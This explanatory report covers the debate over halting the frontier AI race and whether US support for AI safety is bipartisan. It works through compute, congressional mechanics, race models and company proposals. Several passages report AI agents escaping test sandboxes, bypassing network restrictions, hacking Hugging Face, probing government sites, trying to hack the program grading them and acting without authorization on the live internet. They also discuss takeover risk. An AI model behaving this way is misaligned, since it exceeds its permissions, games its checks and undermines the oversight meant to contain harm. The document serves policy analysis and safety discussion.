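# Should governments halt the frontier AI race, and has AI safety become a bipartisan cause in the United States?

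## What a halt would mean and what counts as bipartisan support

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer across many subjects. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the strongest models. The frontier race is their competition with one another and with Chinese developers to build the next such model first.

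Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that by September 2026 some of the industry's leaders were urging Congress to limit the technology. Their appeals made two questions more pressing: whether governments can and should halt the race, and whether Republicans and Democrats in the United States agree on AI safety. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The second question affects the first because neither party can pass much through Congress alone.

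### Chips, data centers and the companies that use them

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. This work is nearly all arithmetic, so developers measure it in compute, the number of operations it takes. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the law blog Inside Privacy. Lawmakers can use a figure like this as a compute threshold, above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

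Work on that scale needs specialized chips, which developers install by the hundred thousand in data centers. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and most of those factories are in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of who uses the chips. It covers five leading developers and measures their capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's chips alone drew 1.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as 1.5 million American homes use, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025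 went to research and training, and the other half went to running its products for customers. Products people already use could keep running if development stopped.

The cost has risen just as steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, five American companies (those three, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace. A government that wanted to restrain frontier development would therefore have few companies to deal with, though they are very large. It would also have to account for the chips that frontier developers do not use, which Epoch AI thinks are probably the majority.

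By Epoch AI's count, the six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but they are not far behind in ability. In October 2026, the best model anyone could download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the hacking skills that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

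Much of the argument for a halt concerns systems that do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round better or faster. If this process ran with little human involvement, AI could advance quickly from today's models to superintelligence, and people might have little time to notice that something had gone wrong. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes chief executives and whistleblowers warning of this outcome.

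AI already takes some part in AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (programs that write and run software on their own), valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. It is harder to measure how much this use speeds up the research.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill outline from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, both on the Democratic left, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower threshold than greatly exceeding people at nearly everything. A developer could plausibly reach it with a model that few researchers would call superintelligent, and one could argue that some existing models are close. Two people who favor "banning superintelligence" may therefore disagree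 about what the ban would forbid next year.

### From testing to a ban

Governments can choose from a range of measures. Mild laws can provide for government testing of powerful models or require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. They can also add outside audits. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bipartisan House bill that does this, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Stricter laws could require an off switch, or make a company obtain federal approval before it releases a model. Such rules may delay a developer, but they are meant to change how companies build AI, and the race can continue under them.

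A halt to frontier AI development can be either a pause or a ban. A pause is temporary and ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A ban has no planned end, and most proposed bans apply only to superintelligence. A slowdown is any measure that reduces the pace of development without stopping it, so it does not count as a halt.

Whether a pause amounts to a ban depends on the condition for ending it. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had its rules and review process in place, which a willing government could arrange in a year or two. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven", which would never end if nobody could supply that proof.

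"AI safety" can refer to any point on this range, and politicians who use the phrase together may want very different things. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House of Representatives founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of lawmakers. The membership list in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) includes both Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose own bill would mainly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Whitesides, a Democrat and one of the founders, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice" and promised "targeted" solutions. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising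 security concerns*, 2026), which is a real sign of interest from a party whose president opposes AI regulation. But neither those seven nor most of the Democrats in the caucus should be counted as votes for a pause.

### How the US government could act

The firmest basis for a halt would be a statute, which both chambers of Congress must pass and the president must sign. In the House, a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, lists the main exceptions. Bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes through budget reconciliation, but strict limits on their contents would make it hard to include a ban on training AI models. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote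 rule by setting a new precedent. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has declined to say since the election whether he would try.

If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can still enact it with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

A president can also act without Congress through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order is quick, but it must rest on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI after returning to office in January 2025. It is doubtful that any president could order a halt this way. Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, while Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated slowdown or pause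 across the industry. She pointed to export controls and product liability as more likely tools.

The 50 states can pass their own AI laws, and a state law can have a wide effect when the companies concerned have their headquarters there, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do in California. Congress can override such laws through preemption, in which a federal law or rule displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption has become one of the main bargaining points in Washington, since many companies would accept a single national standard in exchange for relief from fifty different ones. The bill that Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and it has lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats because of that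 clause. A vote against a federal safety law with preemption is not always a vote against AI safety, because such a law can leave the country with weaker rules than before if the states had gone further.

### Who holds power in Washington

In December 2026, Republicans hold the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterms, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. As of December 4, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats depend on runoff elections in Louisiana on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party but don't belong to it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election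 in final Democratic flip*).

From January, Democrats will chair the committees, run investigations and decide which bills reach a vote. They will not be able to make law by themselves, because they are four votes short of 60 in the Senate and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. In a pre-election interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), Trump said "I'll become Mr. Veto," but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals."

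Even if every Democrat supports an AI bill, it needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and Trump's signature. If Trump vetoes it and every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. That means 11 of the 44 Republican senators and about 30 of the roughly 173 House Republicans, most of whom would be defying their own president. Any statute that halts frontier development before 2029 would almost certainly need Republican votes, and more of them if the bill splits the Democrats.

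### Four tests of bipartisan support

People who disagree about whether AI safety is bipartisan often have different evidence in mind. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because any one can be present without the others.

The first is agreement among voters. A measure passes this test if it is specific and similarly large shares of Republicans and Democrats favor it when a pollster describes it. *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The same voters preferred a temporary ban to having no rules by 63% to 17%. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how much support a ban has. Agreement also differs from salience, which is how much an issue affects voters' choice of candidate. Politicians can safely ignore even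 a nearly universal view if it doesn't affect how people vote.

The second test is joint sponsorship of bills. It is the easiest to pass because it takes only one Republican and one Democrat out of 535 members of Congress. Unlike poll respondents, sponsors publicly endorse a specific bill, but they may not be typical of their parties, and they risk little if the bill never comes to a vote.

Votes by both parties are stronger evidence, since a recorded vote commits every member who votes. A bill that wins a majority of each party clearly has bipartisan support. A bill that passes with one party's votes and a few from the other can become law, but it is weak evidence that the parties agree. Members who vote for a defense or spending package that includes an AI clause may have no view on the clause.

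The last test is backing from party leaders: the president, the Speaker of the House, and the leaders of each party in the two chambers. They largely control whether a bill gets a vote. They also send party cues, which are signals to supporters of their party's position, so their stance can later change what voters and other members think.

Congress in September 2026 shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Roll Call found that several AI safety bills had sponsors from both parties but none had enough support to reach the floor. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could regulate themselves and ruled out a moratorium, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". Yet in the AI Policy Institute poll three months earlier, 83% of Republican voters and 88%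 of Democratic voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

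## Why competing companies do not stop on their own

Mike Johnson's view that AI companies can regulate themselves is plausible only if a company that thinks the race is too fast would slow down even when its rivals did not. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a reason to doubt that it would. The basic argument can be shown with two companies and a few invented numbers.

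### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause or race. Each scores the outcomes by how good they are for itself, counting profit, influence and the chance of disaster. Each gets 5 if both pause and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. The table shows one company's scores, and the last two rows show its scores under different rules.

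| This company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 1 |
| Race | 7 | 3 |
| Race, with a legal penalty of 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth only 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a law, the company compares the first two rows. Racing earns it 7 instead of 5 if its rival pauses, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival races. Racing is better by 2 either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had paused. This happens without either company being reckless or misinformed. Both can sincerely want a joint pause and ask for one in public, but neither can rely on the other's promise, because a company that breaks its promise while the other pauses would earn 7 instead of 5.

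Now suppose the law imposes a penalty of 4 on any company that races. The payoff from racing alone falls to 3, and the payoff from racing together falls to −1. Pausing is then better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both companies pause and neither is penalized. A company can therefore rationally ask for a law that would penalize it for racing. The expected penalty has to be more than 2. If the government caught only half of the offenders, a penalty of 4 would average 2 per offender, and racing would be as good as pausing.

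A penalty isn't always necessary. In the last row there is no law, but racing alone is worth only 4, perhaps because the company fears losing control of what it builds. A company now does better to pause if its rival pauses (5 rather than 4) and to race if its rival races (3 rather than 1). Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither company can gain by switching alone. With these numbers, a company does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Reliable inspection of each other's data centers could give companies that confidence without any fine. Inspection alone would not help in the original game, because a company would still prefer to race even if it knew its rival had paused.

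Some developers are beyond the law's reach. Suppose a third company, in another country, races whatever the other two do. A company that pauses now gets 1, while one that joins the race gets 3, or −1 after the penalty. The law still makes both companies pause, since 1 is better than −1. But each would have had 3 without the law, so the companies, and quite possibly their own government, would have good reason to oppose it.

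The score of 1 applies only if the outsider can win, so this matters more the closer the outsider is. If it is a year behind and the pause lasts three months, the paused companies keep most of their score of 5. The best downloadable Chinese model is only six or seven months behind in hacking skills, so a short American pause would shrink the lead and an open-ended one could end it.

### How careful a racing team will be

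In the two-company game, each company can only pause or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which the report assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

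A team's score is its capability *c* minus its level of safety precautions *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

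In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level *s* and one of them cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). At that point no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which is called a Nash equilibrium. If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

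Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1, which means the largest possible capability advantage equals what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
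| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

*Probability of disaster, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

More teams mean more danger in every column. Adding teams can lower the risk only when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows just its own strength. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Less enmity always lowers the risk, but even at *e* = 0.1, where a rival's success is worth nine-tenths as much as one's own, five teams that know each other's capabilities run a 22% risk.

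Unexpectedly, the teams in the model are always safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Frontier companies publish test scores and use each other's products, so their situation is much closer to the right-hand column than to the left. This complicates the case for openness, but it does not count against checking whether a rival has paused. The harmful information in the model is about how capable a rival is, and an inspector could confirm that a training run has stopped without revealing that.

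The result depends mostly on two assumptions, that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that precautions always cost speed. Neither fits the present industry very well. Several companies sell models of similar strength, and the lead can change within months. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell. The first assumption would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow by itself.

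The teams also choose only once, so none of them can stop halfway, punish a rival that cheats or build trust. The model includes no laws, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and agreements as ways out of the equilibrium. The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and that teams that fully understand the danger may still accept it. Its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

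### What the companies' leaders have asked for

The real companies are under commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible stock-market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" and that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. His account closely matches the first two rows of the payoff table.

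Anthropic had said in June that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Sloan's *The architecture of a pause* (2026). The company did not offer to pause first. Quartz (2026) reported its argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field. Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

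Other calls followed over the summer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has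 shared safety standards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further than before. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face attack involved a large group of AI agents working together, which Amodei thought could within six to 12 months be capable of taking over the entire internet. The essay, published on September 12, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in protest, proposed three steps:

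- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

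Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." None of this amounts to a halt, and Dario Amodei himself wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The second step depends on the government even if every company is willing. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and could well forbid a pact to develop products more slowly. ABC News reported that Amodei, in his plan, asks the US government to consider waivers that would let the companies coordinate. A purely voluntary pause may therefore be illegal, and each company would also have a reason to break it.

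In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and Amodei believed it could be built safely. Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

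On December 6, less than three weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei set conditions for a pause. He wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to Reuters' account in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The pause would also have to be "truly global" and "verifiable", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Amodei called the chance of China joining "very low", "but we should try", and said success could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. He thought a global slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would adopt their own controls, including security and export measures that held China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens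 the Communist Party's rule.

The word "undesirable" in Amodei's November essay is hard to reconcile with his support for a global pause in December. A verified pause that included China would address the worry about authoritarian states, but not the worry about lost benefits. Amodei may have changed his position, or the November essay may have been only about unilateral or unverified pauses.

Nobody can tell from these statements which game the companies are in. A company that would stop once its rivals had stopped and a company that hoped to race ahead at that point would both ask for a joint, verified pause, since both prefer 5 to 3. A government that cannot tell the two apart has reason to add a penalty to any inspections.

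### When OpenAI did stop

OpenAI has twice paused some of its frontier training without waiting for its rivals. The first pause became public on August 18. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. Axios described a two-week pause covering only some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Accounts differ on when the pauses began, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first to July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

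The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, by OpenAI's later account, although the company did not announce it until September 25. An AI agent in a test environment had bypassed its network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese business daily 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers continued as normal.

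OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. In November the company said its frontier training now ran without live internet access.

On September 28, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company was worried about unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

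No rival appears to have announced a matching pause. Anthropic had paused some of its work, but in response to its own failures. It had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models got out of a test environment and reached real systems. 北京商报 reported that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training.

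If the first two rows of the payoff table described every decision, OpenAI would not have paused. The most likely explanation is that a short pause has different payoffs. Nobody was likely to overtake OpenAI in eleven days, its products kept earning money, and another escape might have hurt it more than the delay. Lawmakers were also pressing the companies to slow down, and a company that expects regulation may pause in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. None of these reasons would hold for a pause of a year or more, during which rivals could take the lead and customers could leave. OpenAI's record is good evidence that a frontier company can stop its training quickly when it wants to, but not that it would stay stopped for long while others raced.

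Amodei puts more faith in voluntary action. In the November essay, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them so. He calls this a "race to the top", and it fairly challenges the assumption that precautions only slow a company down. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence to lead, which induces others to do the same. Competition for recruits may well spread the use of outside evaluators and better testing, but it gives no company a reason to stop.

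### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

When leading companies ask for regulation, many people suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable here because audits and safety reports cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a big one, and a limit on the pace of development tends to keep the leading companies ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares based on a possible $30 trillion market. In his first essay, Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

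Even a full pause on training might suit the leading companies for a while, because they could keep selling their current models and save the billions they spend building new ones. If the companies arranged a pause among themselves, it would look very much like a cartel.

There is some evidence against the suspicion that Amodei wants regulation to entrench Anthropic. A company trying to entrench itself would normally want a weak federal law that preempts state laws and protects it from lawsuits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead asks for a federal law that is mostly a floor states can exceed, and that leaves compliant companies liable for the harm they cause. A compute threshold would also spare small developers, since very few companies can afford the largest training runs. Two of the measures, embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait, applied to Anthropic before anyone else.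 These burdens are modest, though, and a company could accept them in exchange for influence over the rules.

The objection is mainly about who should write the rules. A slowdown can still be a good idea even if the companies have selfish reasons to want one. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and describes a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share as a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf disputes that the industry should police itself. That is an argument for having legislators set the terms of a halt and someone other than the companies decide when it ends.

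### Would a convinced government join the race?

The case for legal penalties depends on a government wanting the race to stop, and it may not. Officials who believe that AI will determine which countries win wars and lead economically have an obvious reason to want it first, and the same demonstrations that frighten them may also make AI more attractive to them. Governments would then subsidize the race or run part of it themselves.

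President Trump's conduct in September supports this worry. In the same week that he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to Condon, his reason was that the country was "leading China by a lot" and would keep its lead. Amodei's argument against a unilateral pause rests on a similar fear of authoritarian states, so the companies' warnings can strengthen a government's wish to race as well as its wish to regulate.

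One reply is that a government can believe AI is powerful and still doubt that anyone can control it, which weakens the case for racing. A government that sees AI as a decisive weapon would put the payoff for racing alone above the 7 in the table. One that expects to lose control of the weapon would put it lower, perhaps at 4, and assurance that the other side will stop may then be enough for it to stop too. Trump accepts that AI is valuable and dismisses the fears about it, which is the combination most favorable to racing. A leader who took loss of control seriously could reach a different decision from the same facts about China.

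Unlike the companies, governments can also bind every developer in the country at once, restrict chip exports, and negotiate with other governments. Even a government that wanted to win the race might merge several competing projects into one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging five teams into two would lower the risk, but raising the enmity between them from 0.5 to 1 would cancel most or all of the benefit. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk stays at about 67% after both changes.

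This objection is harder to answer than the one about capture, because a better-drafted law cannot fix it. A legal penalty can solve the companies' problem only if a government chooses to impose it, and the US government faces much the same choice with China that OpenAI and Anthropic face with each other.

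## Whether a halt would do more good than harm

Even a government that could stop the race should do so only if the benefits outweigh the harm. That depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how much a halt would reduce that risk, and what people would lose by waiting. Researchers have argued about the likelihood for decades, but they have much less evidence about what a halt would achieve.

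### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are probably the best-known advocates of a halt. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped to write a shorter statement of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Its key points can serve as the premises of an argument:

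1. AI will not level off at human ability.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion is that governments should halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction without such a response at "upward of 90%". The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that nothing milder would work nearly as well.

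The first premise is the easiest to defend. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Companies also have a reason to make the second premise true, because customers pay for systems that can finish long tasks.

The third premise causes the most disagreement. Developers don't write a model's goals directly. They reward good results during training, and the model may learn to pursue something else that earned the reward. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI does or aims at and what its developers intended. MIRI's researchers think it is nearly inevitable with anything like present methods. Amodei thinks that careful training and better ways of looking inside a model can make the risk "very small". Nobody can test either opinion on a superintelligence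 before one exists.

Amodei also partly disputes the fourth premise. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI. If he is right, a misaligned system might do great damage without killing everyone.

Suppose someone estimates the probability of each of the first four premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the four estimates. To reach MIRI's figure of 90%, the estimates must average about 97%. If each is only 56%, the product is still about 10%, which most people would consider an alarming chance of extinction.

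One can want a halt while being much less certain of catastrophe than MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence without claiming that catastrophe is likely. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Like the pause "until safety is proven" in the institute's survey, such a prohibition might never end.

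Advocates have since restated the case, this time citing actual events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. A week later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

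### The risk from current models

In August, Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. It added that it could be wrong if models recognize tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report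 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their check was fairly light. But their reason for agreeing matters more to the question of a halt than the agreement itself, because if weakness is what makes models safe, they become less safe as they improve.

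They are improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR, in estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate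 properly. METR adds that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The summer's incidents bear on the third premise. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task in the attack on Hugging Face, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Anthropic has explained its own incidents in two ways. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test environment, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a security failure and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.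 The second explanation is more convincing, because misconfiguration can't explain why Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test, where the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

These incidents are good evidence that current training does not reliably produce the behavior developers want, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to take control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

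### How likely, and how soon

Forecasts of the danger differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

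Respondents to the same survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey is three years old and predates the acceleration that METR measured. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Amodei says only that AI may be capable of it "in the near future".

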